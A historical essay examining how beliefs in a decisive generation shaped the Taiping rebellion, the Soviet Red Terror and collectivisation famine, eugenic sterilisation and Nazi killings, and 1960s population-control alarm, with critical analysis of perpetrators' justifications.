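Southern China would probably have seen a revolt in these years even without Hong's visions. Russell cites research showing that in the preceding century the population had grown more than twice as fast as the farmland. Peasants owed their taxes in silver, which was draining abroad to pay for opium, so the real burden kept rising. Britain's victory in the Opium War of 1839–1842 then humiliated the dynasty, and Canton lost its monopoly on Western trade, which put thousands of porters and boatmen out of work. Hakka villages were fighting their longer-settled neighbours, the Punti, and local officials, who served short terms, preferred not to report it. Joining the God Worshippers gave Hakka families protection. Open war came only after officials in Guangxi province moved to suppress the society in 1850. Persecution has helped set off violence in other religious groups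 too.

The historian Vincent Shih concluded that without Hong "there would have been rebellion of some type". The Triads alone had staged 55 uprisings in the south-east between 1800 and 1840. None of those founded a state, whereas the Taiping held Nanjing for eleven years. Russell attributes the difference to the Taiping's religion, which gave frightened and uprooted people a place in a great mission and gave their leaders extraordinary control over them. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a secular revolt would have stayed small. The Nian rebels in northern China fought the same weakened dynasty until 1868.

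The belief is most clearly to blame for the massacres of Manchu families. Hatred of the Manchus was much older than Hong's religion, but the commission to destroy demons required killing children, which the Triads' aim of restoring the Ming did not. The recorded massacres killed tens of thousands of people, less than 1% of even the lowest estimate of the war's toll. The belief may also have indirectly caused far more deaths, if it turned a regional revolt into a war for the whole empire. Its hold probably weakened as the war went on. Platt writes that most people who supported the Taiping were not millenarians and simply wanted relief from a corrupt and negligent government.

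## Soviet terror and forced collectivisation, 1918–1933

The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that seized power in Russia in November 1917, thought they were starting the last revolution humanity would need. In 1918 their secret police began shooting people for belonging to the wrong class. From late 1929 the government forced the peasants onto collective farms, and in the famine that followed at least five and a half million people died. The shootings, like most of the killing in France and China, took place during a civil war, but the famine came in peacetime, so the effects of the leaders' beliefs are easier to separate from the effects of war.

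### The last class struggle

In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels described all history as a struggle between classes. They thought capitalism was dividing people into the bourgeoisie, who owned the factories, and the proletariat, who had only their labour to sell. They expected the workers to overthrow the owners and end class rule for good, since there would be no class beneath the workers to exploit. Marx believed this would happen sooner or later but set no deadline, so a failed rising only meant that the workers had to wait for the next one.

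Vladimir Lenin, the Bolsheviks' leader, took the First World War as proof that capitalism was finished. In the autumn of 1917 he wrote that a world revolution was about to begin, and he told his party, "History will not forgive us if we do not assume power now." Most Marxists had expected socialism to start in an industrial country, but Russia was a poor country of peasants, so Lenin was counting on a German revolution to follow. In March 1918 he told a party congress that the Bolsheviks were doomed without one. Until it came, he believed, their small party had to hold out on behalf of workers everywhere.

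### The Red Terror

By the summer of 1918 the Bolsheviks were fighting the Whites, an alliance of monarchists and conservatives. Allied troops were landing in the north, and peasants were resisting the seizure of their grain. On 30 August an assassin killed the head of the Petrograd secret police, and someone shot and wounded Lenin in Moscow. The government executed Fanny Kaplan for the attack on Lenin, but *Red Terror at 100* (Bird, 2018) notes that her confusion under questioning has left serious doubt that she did it. Within four days the authorities in Petrograd had shot more than 500 hostages.

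On 4 September the commissar for internal affairs sent local governments a telegram, translated as *Intensification of the Red Terror* (1918). He complained that despite all the talk of mass terror, it "really does not exist". He told them to take hostages from the bourgeoisie and the officers, respond to the least resistance with "mass shooting", and report any local officials who wavered. The next day the Council of People's Commissars, the Soviet cabinet, passed the Red Terror decree. It ordered the isolation of "class enemies" in concentration camps and made anyone associated with White organisations, plots or rebellions liable to be shot, but it required the police to publish the names of those they shot, with reasons.

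That autumn Martin Latsis, a senior officer of the Cheka, the secret police, told his men to decide cases by the accused's class, origins, education and profession. They were not to search the files for evidence that the person had acted or spoken against the Soviets. "We are exterminating the bourgeoisie as a class," he wrote. Under the Jacobins a former noble could at least plead devotion to the Revolution, but Latsis's instructions made such a defence irrelevant.

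Lenin thought this went too far. In *A Little Picture in Illustration of Big Problems*, which he wrote that winter, he accused Latsis of going to "absurd lengths", while calling him one of the party's finest members. He believed Latsis had only meant that the state must suppress exploiters who tried to regain power. In the article, Lenin mainly wanted officials to make use of people from the old order, and he praised a small-town council that had threatened three manufacturers with prison unless they built a sawmill and a tannery. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, did not print the article until 1926, so it can hardly have restrained the Cheka at the time.

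Reports in the official press up to November 1918 suggest 10,000 to 15,000 victims, according to Bird. The encyclopedia article *Red Terror* says the police moved on in 1919 to former landlords, entrepreneurs and Cossacks, and in 1920 to peasants in rebellious provinces and to captured White officers and their families. Estimates for the whole period to 1922 run from 50,000 to 600,000. The range for killings by the Whites is about as wide, even excluding pogroms against Jews. The Whites were not seeking a classless society, so the civil war probably accounts for much of the killing on both sides, and the Bolsheviks' choice of victims is clearer evidence of the influence of their beliefs than the death toll.

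### Kautsky, Trotsky and Dewey on ends and means

Karl Kautsky, the best-known Marxist theorist in Germany, also expected workers to end class rule one day, but he did not think anyone could hurry it. He held that if most people in a country rejected socialism, its time had not yet come. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly and dissolved it in January 1918. Kautsky thought everything they did afterwards followed from that, because a minority that rules without consent has to rule by force.

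In *Terrorism & Communism* (1919), Kautsky granted that the Bolsheviks had the best of motives but objected on moral grounds that an end can justify only means in keeping with it. Socialists had condemned generals and barons for placing little value on human life, and now the Bolsheviks were doing the same. He also had a practical objection to Lenin's promise to shoot the crooks who were joining the party. Even the Revolutionary Tribunal of 1793 had sat in public, but the Cheka worked in secret and often without hearing the accused, so crooks could join it and shoot their critics. Kautsky argued that only a free press could expose them.

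Leon Trotsky, who commanded the Red Army, replied in 1920 with a book of the same title. Claudin's *Democracy and Dictatorship in Lenin and Kautsky* says he wrote it on the armoured train that took him around the front. Trotsky argued that anyone who accepts war or revolution has already accepted killing as a means, and that the amount of repression is then "a question of expediency". He said prison would not deter the Bolsheviks' enemies, because they did not expect the government to last long enough to keep them there, but shooting would, since a revolution "kills individuals, and intimidates thousands". Asked how this differed from the tsar's terror, he answered that the tsar's police had attacked workers, whereas the Cheka shot landlords, capitalists and generals. He blamed the bloodshed on foreign intervention, and said that if revolution had come first in Germany, France and England,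 Russia's would have been almost bloodless.

Trotsky's points about prison and Kautsky's acceptance of some violence are good, but his own theory makes the terror harder to defend. He believed that the workers were bound to win and that White terror could only delay them. If so, the Red Terror could only speed up their victory, and Trotsky admitted this, calling it "a pure question of acceleration". But he added that the bourgeoisie would otherwise strangle the Soviet state before revolution reached Europe, and might drag all of society "into the abyss", which made the stakes decisive again. He offered no way to tell whether a particular shooting helped. Meanwhile, the Cheka was holding members of rival socialist parties as hostages for the behaviour of their comrades. Trotsky defended repressing these parties by saying that they had helped to organise White armies.

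By 1938 Trotsky was in exile, Stalin was executing old Bolsheviks after show trials, and critics argued that Stalin had merely continued what Trotsky began. Trotsky's *Their Morals and Ours* rejects the comparison. He took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that made hostages of army commanders' relatives, called it "a necessary measure", and claimed that it had led to scarcely a single execution. He judged such measures by whom they served. He did rule out some means, including any attempt to make the masses happy "without their participation", in the extract in Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006). That rule seems hard to reconcile with dissolving the Constituent Assembly.

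The American philosopher John Dewey had chaired the commission that examined Stalin's charges against Trotsky. In his reply, *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938), he agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, and he did not appeal to the sanctity of life. But he distinguished two senses of "end", the result people intend and the result they get, and argued that only the second can justify what they do. To know whether class war would liberate mankind, Trotsky would have had to compare its effects with those of other methods. Instead he deduced that it would from a supposed law of history. Dewey compared this to a doctor who derives the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need to examine anything further. Even if Trotsky's law of history were true, it would not follow that class war leads to freedom.

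The argument from decisive stakes assumes that extreme means make the good outcome more likely. Dewey's objection applies to this premise, which needs its own evidence however high the stakes are.

### Ten years to catch up

The revolutions in Germany and Hungary had failed, and by the late 1920s Joseph Stalin led a Soviet Union that was still alone. On 4 February 1931 he spoke to a conference of factory managers who had just promised to raise industrial output by 45% that year. Output had risen by 25% in 1930, against a target of at least 31%. Some people were asking whether the country could slow down a little. Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, said that it could not. He argued that the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles and Lithuanians, British and French, and Japanese had all beaten Russia because it was backward. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries,"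 he said. The country had ten years to close the gap, or "we shall go under" ("be crushed" in another translation).

Stalin expressed all four parts of the belief in a decisive generation. He said that the Soviet cause would free the workers of the whole world and that the duty to them ranked above the duty to the Soviet people. He also said that defeat would destroy the first workers' state, that the deadline was ten years, and that success depended "only on us". He was trying to get more work out of managers who had missed their target, so some of this was exaggeration. But he wrote in much the same way in private, warning his colleague Vyacheslav Molotov in September 1930 that Poland was assembling an alliance for war against the Soviet Union.

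### Grain, deportations and famine

The plan needed foreign machinery, and the government paid for much of it by exporting grain. The government also needed grain to feed a fast-growing number of factory workers. Peasants did not want to sell at the low prices the state offered, and from early 1928 officials took grain by force. Collective farms made this easier, because the state could collect from one farm instead of dozens of households. In August 1930 Stalin told Molotov to push grain exports much harder, warning that the new steel and engineering works would otherwise be at risk.

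In December 1929 Stalin announced the "liquidation of the kulaks as a class". Kulaks were supposedly rich peasants, but in practice the word came to cover almost anyone who resisted. In 1930 and 1931 the police deported about 1.8 million people to remote settlements, where hundreds of thousands died. Many other peasants killed their animals rather than hand them over to the collective farms. The number of horses fell by about half in five years, which left the farms short of animals to pull ploughs.

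The harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor, partly because of the weather and partly because of this disruption. The state kept collecting grain and exported about five million tonnes in 1931. In 1932 it exported nearly two million more, enough to feed several million people for a year. A law of August 1932 allowed courts to impose the death penalty for theft from collective farms, even of small amounts of grain. That winter officials searched homes in Ukraine for hidden food and cut off supplies to villages that missed their quotas, and in January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop hungry peasants from leaving. The same month, in a report celebrating the plan's success, Stalin (1933) quoted a Polish newspaper's judgement that collectivisation had reached "an impasse".

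The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that the famine killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people. The demographer Oleh Wolowyna and his colleagues estimate about 8.7 million deaths, including 3.9 million in Ukraine. In Kazakhstan, officials forced nomadic herders to settle while taking their animals for meat. About 1.5 million people died there, including more than a third of all Kazakhs.

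Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the famine. Robert Conquest believed that he used hunger to break Ukraine, and many governments now recognise the famine there as genocide. Davies and Wheatcroft think that he did not plan the famine and that it resulted from a reckless policy. The economists Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian found higher death rates in areas with more ethnic Ukrainians, both inside and outside Ukraine, which is hard to explain by recklessness alone. Stalin wrote in August 1932 that "we may lose Ukraine". Rulers commonly fear losing a province, whether or not they hold a theory about humanity's future.

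The Bolsheviks would probably have coerced the peasants to some extent anyway, since they had also requisitioned grain during the civil war. But in the famine of 1921–1922 they accepted American aid that fed about ten million people, while in 1933 they denied that there was a famine. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik as committed to world socialism as Stalin, had argued for slower growth in co-operation with the peasants, and Stalin removed him from the leadership in 1929. So the belief did not determine the policy. The deadline gave Stalin a reason to reject the slower course, and probably to keep collecting and exporting grain after the harvests failed. It is reasonable to blame the deadline for a large part of the deaths, though a smaller part in Ukraine than elsewhere.

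### Did the German invasion prove Stalin right?

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, ten years and four months after the speech. Stalin argued in 1946 that industrialisation and collectivisation had made victory possible, and his admirers still do. The argument has some merit, because a country without heavy industry would have lost. In 1942 the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks as Germany, many of them in plants that dated from the 1930s.

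Stalin's forecast was less precise than it looks. Hitler was not yet in power in 1931, and Germany does not appear in Stalin's list of the countries that had beaten Russia. Being right about the danger also does not show that he chose the right response. The danger justifies his policy only if a gentler one would have left the army too weak, and collectivisation harmed the war effort in some ways. The country had to use part of its new industrial capacity to build tractors to replace the horses it had lost. Stalin then wasted much of what the factories had gained. He had thousands of officers shot or imprisoned in 1937 and 1938, and he dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion. The Germans took about three million prisoners in the first six months.

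Economists have estimated what a different policy would have achieved. The most favourable well-known account of the Soviet economy is Robert Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003), which argues that it was one of the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century. Allen credits heavy investment in steel and machinery, along with output targets and easy credit that led factories to hire rural people whom profit-seeking firms would have turned away. But when he simulated the same investment programme without collectivisation, keeping the peasant farms and markets of the 1920s, the economy grew nearly as fast. In his model, collectivisation helped a little, mainly by driving people from the land into the towns.

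In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski built a growth model with two sectors, farming and everything else. They used data from 1885–1913 and 1928–1940 to estimate what had kept workers and capital from moving into industry, and then projected the tsarist economy forward. Compared with that projection, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of about 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940. A generation born in 1940 would have gained about 16.5%, had there been no war. In a later version, they found that the Soviet economy moved labour into industry quickly, but that productivity suffered in both sectors.

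They and Allen disagree mainly about the tsarist economy. Allen thinks its growth depended on a boom in grain exports and would have faded, in which case the projection is too generous. The projection also carries on from 1913, which nobody in 1928 could choose to do. The model measures losses in consumption, so it can't show how many tanks a different government would have had in 1941. Allen's simulation is more useful here because it starts from the choice Stalin actually faced. Its results help defend rapid industrialisation but give very little support to the policy that caused the famine.

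### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, communists who took power in Cambodia in April 1975, tried a similar programme in less than four years. They marched about two million people out of the capital within days, abolished money and private property, and put almost everyone to work on collective farms. Their leaders boasted that they would reach communism faster than any other country by skipping the intermediate stages. Their four-year plan set a target of three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the earlier average. Local officials who could not meet the target often delivered the rice anyway and left the growers to starve. Out of a population of about eight million, between 1.5 and 2 million people died of execution, hunger, overwork and disease. The leaders also feared that Vietnam would take over the country, and their raids across the border provoked the Vietnamese invasion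 that overthrew them in January 1979.

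## Eugenic sterilisation and killing, 1907–1945

Eugenicists feared a slow decline rather than a sudden catastrophe. They thought that people they called unfit were having more children than everyone else, and that this would permanently ruin a nation's heredity within a few generations. The United States, Sweden and Germany sterilised more than half a million people under laws that grew out of this fear. Nazi Germany, which carried out most of the sterilisations, went on to murder disabled patients and then the Jews of Europe. The Jacobins and the Bolsheviks had relied on theories of history that were hard to test, but the eugenicists' fear depended on rates of inheritance that anyone with some algebra could work out. A few geneticists did so before most of the laws were passed.

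### The fear of being outbred

Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, believed that people inherit intelligence and character much as they inherit height. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, quote his definition of eugenics, which included helping the "more suitable races or strains of blood" to win out quickly against the others. He had explained why speed mattered in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He thought that able and prudent people married later than others. In his example, one man marries at 22, another saves money and waits until 33, and their descendants do the same. The first family has more children and fits more generations into a century, so it soon outnumbers the second.

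Madison Grant, a New York lawyer, set out a theory of race in *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916). He thought immigrants were replacing the "Nordic" Americans he credited with the country's achievements. He proposed sterilising criminals and the insane first, then gradually extending sterilisation to "worthless race types", and he expected this to solve the problem in about a hundred years.

Many doctors and politicians shared the alarm. At a eugenics congress in London in 1912, the former prime minister Arthur Balfour called the study of eugenics "one of the greatest and most pressing necessities of our day" (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*). Much of the worry concerned the "feeble-minded", a loose label for people with mild intellectual disabilities that officials also applied to many who were merely poor or had broken sexual rules. *Feeble-Mindedness;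 Its Cause and Consequences* (Duggan 1915), a review of a book by the psychologist Henry Goddard, told American doctors that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feeble-minded. In Britain the number of certified "defectives" seemed almost to double in two decades (Aylward and McGuire 2025, *Defective data*), though such a count also goes up when officials look harder. In 1929 an official committee urged the British government to consider sterilisation.

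Eugenicists held some parts of the belief in a decisive generation more firmly than others. They were surest that the damage would be permanent, because they thought schools and better housing could not repair it. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett wrote that "education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that it helps the person but not the person's children. They also thought that the living had to act. But they usually thought only a nation or a race was at stake, and their deadline was vague. Robespierre gave the deputies a few months and Stalin gave his managers ten years, whereas a eugenicist who spoke of a few generations meant about a century.

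### Who was sterilised and who decided

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, as *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* notes. The law let institutions sterilise inmates whom a panel of doctors thought incapable of improvement. California followed in 1909 and sterilised more people than any other state. The head of a Californian institution needed state officials to approve a sterilisation but did not have to hold a hearing. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* puts California's total at about 20,000, out of almost 70,000 nationwide. Other counts put the national figure nearer 60,000.

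Virginia had a lawyer draft its 1924 sterilisation law to survive a court challenge. Before an inmate could be sterilised, the institution's superintendent had to petition its board and notify the inmate and a guardian, and the board then held a hearing, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). The state's test case was a young woman, Carrie Buck. Blackman (2014), in *Constitutional Faces*, says that officials classed her as feeble-minded because she had a child outside marriage, and that she had conceived the child when a man raped her. The hearing did little to protect her, because her lawyer had served on the institution's board and called no witnesses.

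The Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that since the state sometimes asks its best citizens to die for it, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State", "in order to prevent our being swamped with incompetence". He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilisation, and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Buck's daughter, the third generation, was a baby when witnesses judged her abnormal, and she later made her school's honour roll.

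Holmes's comparison with soldiers is a mild version of the argument from decisive stakes, since it weighs a limited harm to one person against a disaster for everybody. The argument works only if the disaster is coming and sterilisation would prevent it, and the Court took both for granted. The opinion also gives a more practical motive. The DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (1)* explains that Virginia was supporting many people who could safely leave and earn their own living once sterilised.

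Sweden's sterilisation law applied from 1935 to 1975 and allowed doctors to approve the operation without the patient's consent. About 63,000 people were sterilised under it, more than nine in ten of them women. Many signed a form, but some did so to get out of an institution or to obtain an abortion, so nobody can say exactly how many chose freely.

The German government passed its sterilisation law on 14 July 1933, less than six months after Hitler came to power. It covered severe alcoholism and eight supposedly hereditary conditions, including feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, epilepsy, blindness and deafness. Doctors had to report anyone with any of these conditions. A Hereditary Health Court of one judge and two doctors then decided the case in private. Patients could appeal once, and if they lost, the police could take them to the surgeon by force. In their first year, the courts approved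 sterilisation in about nine in ten of the cases they decided. Feeble-mindedness was the most common ground, and examiners tested for it partly with general-knowledge questions, such as who Bismarck was. Several thousand people, most of them women, died from the operation.

| Country | First law | Who decided | People sterilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 (Indiana) | Heads and boards of institutions | 60,000–70,000, up to the 1970s |
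| Germany | 1933 | Courts of one judge and two doctors | About 400,000, up to 1945 |
| Sweden | 1934 | Doctors and the national medical board | About 63,000, up to 1975 |

Sweden sterilised at least as many people relative to its population as Germany did, but it did so over forty years, and many of them were women who wanted the operation.

### What sterilisation could achieve

Most geneticists of the time assumed that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene. Everyone has two copies of each gene, and a recessive trait appears only in people whose copies are both faulty. People with one faulty copy are healthy carriers who can pass it on. If a fraction *q* of all copies are faulty and people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction *q*² of people have the trait and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. For a trait found in 1 person in 100, *q* is 0.1, and 18 people in 100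 are carriers. The affected people have only a tenth of the faulty copies, so sterilising all of them leaves carriers able to pass on the other nine-tenths.

If no affected person has children, all the parents of the next generation are either carriers or free of the faulty gene. The share of gene copies that are faulty therefore falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*²), which simplifies to *q*/(1 + *q*). After *n* generations it is *q*/(1 + *nq*). As the trait becomes rarer, healthy carriers hold a larger share of the faulty copies, so each further round of sterilisation achieves less. Punnett published the results in 1917, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy.

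| People with the trait | Carriers per affected person | Generations needed from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 198 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 630 | 306 |

Punnett took the American rate of feeble-mindedness to be 3 in 1,000, and calculated that reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 8,000 years.

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher replied in *The Eugenics Review* in 1924. Using Punnett's assumptions, he looked at the first generation instead of the distant goal. If the gene's frequency, *q*, starts at 0.1, it falls to 0.091, and the number of affected people per 10,000 falls from 100 to about 83, a drop of 17.4%. After three generations the drop is over 40%. For a starting rate of 3 in 1,000, Fisher put the first drop at over 11%, though the formula gives about 10%. He also rejected the assumptions, because he doubted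 that one gene explained all feeble-mindedness and thought that affected people often had children with each other, which would make sterilisation work faster.

Punnett's and Fisher's calculations were both correct, but neither supports the fear of imminent ruin. Fisher's figure suggests that sterilisation would have some effect, but not that it was urgent. By the same formula, Grant's hundred years, or about four generations, would only halve the frequency of a trait that started at 1 in 100. Change is also slow in the other direction. If affected people had twice as many children as everyone else, the trait would rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 84 in a generation. A later generation could reverse that increase, so the model has no point of no return.

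The formula does not apply to Fisher's larger worry, that the professional classes were having too few children, because many genes affect ability and selection on such traits works differently. Fisher thought that low birth rates among the able had helped to bring down Egypt and Babylon. According to Bodmer and colleagues, later data did not support the simple relation he assumed between intelligence and family size.

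The Eugenics Society, the main British campaign group, was more interested in Fisher's 17% figure than in the assumptions behind it. Its president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for "something technical and rather difficult to understand" that would impress doctors. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929), an address to a medical society in Bristol, credited Fisher with predicting a fall of one-third, nearly double his published figure. Then Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who knew many of the families, pointed out that only about 5% of certified defectives had a parent who was also certified. On Punnett's assumptions, the share should have been about 19%. Fisher then said he had meant his figure only as an academic correction to Punnett, and by the end of 1930 the Society had removed the figure from its main pamphlet.

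Some eugenicists concluded from the slow rate that harsher measures were needed, and wanted to find the carriers. This would not have worked either. Penrose (1946), a geneticist who had spent years studying patients with intellectual disabilities, thought that about two in three people carry at least one serious recessive defect.

### From sterilisation to killing patients

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche proposed killing some incurable patients, which they called "the destruction of life unworthy of life". Germany had just lost a war in which two million of its soldiers died, and Binding and Hoche thought it wrong to spend scarce money on people they considered already mentally dead. Most German doctors rejected the idea at the time. Under the Nazis it reached the government. According to postwar testimony, Hitler told the head of the doctors' league in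 1935 that he would take up such killing once a war had started, when the churches would find it harder to resist.

German doctors began killing disabled children in 1939. That autumn Hitler signed a letter authorising a programme to kill disabled adults, and backdated it to the first day of the war. Historians call the programme T4, after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. Institutions filled in a form for each patient, giving the diagnosis, the length of stay and the work the patient could do. Three doctors who had usually never met the patient marked the form for life or death. By August 1941 the staff had gassed about 70,000 people at six centres. One of the programme's statisticians calculated that these deaths would save 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

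The earlier law helped make the killings possible by teaching doctors to report patients to the state, and propaganda for it had described the same patients as a burden on the nation. But fear of hereditary decline explains the killings poorly. Long-stay patients in closed institutions were having hardly any children, and the state could already sterilise the rest, so killing them did almost nothing for the heredity of later generations. The United States and Sweden sterilised people for decades without moving on to murder. The organisers of the killings used the forms to ask about work because they wanted to save money and free hospital beds for the war, but they killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work.

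Many T4 staff later went to Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, the camps in occupied Poland where the Germans gassed well over a million Jews.

### Himmler's argument at Posen

On 6 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Nazi Party leaders at Posen (now Poznań) in occupied Poland that he had not felt justified in exterminating Jewish men and then letting their children grow up to "wreak vengeance on our children and grandchildren" (translated in the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*). So he had decided "to make these people disappear from the face of the earth". In May 1944 he gave generals the same reason and said that sparing the children would have been cowardly (Birkbeck, *On German soil*). He had used similar reasoning about Slavs in a speech on 4 October 1943, when he called it a crime against German blood to worry about them because this would make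 life harder for "our sons and grandsons" (German History in Documents and Images).

In these passages Himmler claimed to be protecting later Germans from revenge. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, heard the speech of 6 October and put the point more strongly in his diary, writing that his own generation had to solve the "Jewish question" completely because later ones would no longer dare to. His entry contains nearly every element of a belief in a decisive generation: a permanent result, a chance that will not return, and a duty that falls on the living.

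Himmler argued that the children had to be killed because they might later take revenge, but his men had created that danger by murdering their parents. By his reasoning, each killing was a reason for another, and the killing could not stop until nobody was left.

The speeches are limited evidence of what caused the Holocaust because they came late. German units had been shooting Jewish children since the summer of 1941, and most of the victims were already dead. Germany was also losing the war, and *Himmler's Posen speech* suggests that Himmler spoke so openly largely to implicate his listeners and make it harder for them to turn against the regime. On 4 October he had justified the killing differently, claiming that Jews would have sabotaged the war effort, as the Nazis falsely believed they had done in 1916 and 1917. Hitler had publicly threatened in January 1939 that the Jews of Europe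 would be annihilated if there was a world war. The talk of grandchildren therefore probably did more to help the killers accept the murder of children than to bring about the genocide. It reached the lower ranks in some form. Oskar Gröning, an SS man at Auschwitz, later recalled thinking that the enemy was not the children themselves but "the blood in them".

### What urgency explains

The fear of decline did the most harm in the German sterilisation programme. Most of the people the courts ordered sterilised lived outside institutions, and many had jobs, so the state saved little by operating on them. Most were not Jewish, and the law's stated purpose was to prevent hereditary illness among Germans. Racism shaped the programme's ideal of a pure nation and directly explains some operations outside the law, such as the secret sterilisation in 1937 of several hundred children of German women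 and African soldiers. But dictatorship also contributed greatly to the programme's scale. British eugenicists had the same fear and the backing of leading scientists, but Parliament rejected their much milder bill.

In the United States, fear of hereditary decline helped to pass the sterilisation laws and to persuade the Supreme Court to uphold them, but the wish to empty expensive institutions did more to keep the sterilisations going. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977, long after geneticists had stopped predicting such decline. Cost and war explain most of the T4 killings. The Nazis targeted the Jews because of antisemitism, which also underlay their belief that Germany was in a final struggle with the Jews. That belief made it easier to argue that none could be spared.

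### Who objected, and with what effect

Some of the earliest criticism came from other eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London attacked American research on inherited mental defect for its "fallacious methods of reasoning" (Cain, *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*). Virginia nevertheless used Harry Laughlin, from the American office Heron had criticised, as an expert against Carrie Buck, whom he had never met. Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2024), in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science*, name the biologist H. S. Jennings and the psychologist Horace Mann Bond among the Americans who urged scepticism, but none of them stopped the laws. Pierce Butler, a Catholic, was the only judge to dissent in Buck's case, and according to the encyclopedia article *Buck v. Bell*, he wrote no opinion. Pope Pius XI condemned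 eugenic sterilisation in 1930, but the German government passed its sterilisation law anyway.

Objectors in Britain had more success. Doctors doubted the science. One speaker in *Sterilization of the Unfit*, the record of a medical debate, argued that because only a third of the children in affected families were affected, preventing 100 cases would also prevent the births of 200 normal children. In July 1931 the House of Commons rejected the Eugenics Society's bill for voluntary sterilisation by 167 votes to 89, with Labour members casting 130 of the votes against. Some opponents asked how a person whom the law considered mentally deficient could give real consent, an objection that applied even if sterilisation would benefit later generations.

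British geneticists were more timid about Germany. In 1934 a member of their professional body, the Genetical Society, was concerned about Nazi statements about Jews and proposed that the society comment publicly on press claims about heredity. The society rejected the proposal by ten votes to five. Its president, J. B. S. Haldane, privately sympathised but feared a split. In his own book, *Heredity and Politics*, Haldane (1938) later questioned the biological case for Germany's compulsory sterilisations.

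In Germany a few people protested against the killing of patients. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge who oversaw the guardianship of some of them, accused the organisers of murder in 1940, and the government forced him to retire. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon, which people secretly copied and passed around the country. Three weeks later Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of adult patients. Galen's protest and the public unease behind it probably contributed, though the organisers had also roughly reached their original target of 70,000 deaths. The killing of children continued. Within a year or so doctors and nurses in ordinary hospitals were again killing adults, by starvation and overdoses, and this went on until the end of the war.

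## Coercive population control in India and China

After the Second World War, few governments still defended sterilising people on hereditary grounds, and the fear about births shifted from who was having children to how many were being born. By the late 1960s, prominent scientists were forecasting that population growth would cause mass famine within a decade or two. Indian officials and doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, many of them under threat, and in 1980 the Chinese government told almost all couples to have only one child. For a while, the older fear about who was having children had overlapped with the fear about numbers. In *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, the historian Gyan Prakash quotes an Indian planning committee that worried in 1940 about the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata".

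### The forecast and its record

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years. Farmers can raise output only by farming more land or getting more from each field, and Malthusians doubted that they could keep doubling it. After 1945 modern medicine cut death rates in Asia while birth rates stayed high, so the problem looked urgent.

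In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) estimated that the world's population was doubling every 37 years. He calculated that at that rate there would be about 100 people on every square yard of the planet in 900 years. He called it absurd to assume that growth would continue at that rate, and used the calculation only to show that growth had to stop at some point. He was worried about the near future, because "the next nine years will probably tell the story". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

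Ehrlich's book contains all four parts of the belief in a decisive generation. He wrote that mankind might "breed itself into oblivion" and that population pressure could ruin the planet permanently. He gave the world a few years and told Americans that it was their job to act. He wanted population control at home, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and wanted the United States to use its power to push other countries into it. In a final chapter on what would happen if he was wrong, he answered that people would still be better fed and better housed, which leaves out anyone a government had sterilised by force in the meantime.

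According to Smithsonian Magazine, biologists knew Ehrlich for his groundbreaking work on how butterflies and flowering plants evolved together, though he was not a demographer or an agronomist. The Conversation's *A long fuse* says the book sold more than two million copies and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. World Bank president Robert McNamara shared Ehrlich's alarm. In a 1969 speech reported in Dawn, he said that the threat of unmanageable population pressure was "very much like the threat of nuclear war".

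| Ehrlich's forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve | 1970s | Famines killed a few million |
| The world death rate rises substantially | 1970s | It fell |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people | 1980 | India had added that many by the early 1980s, without mass famine |
| England probably no longer exists | 2000 | It did |

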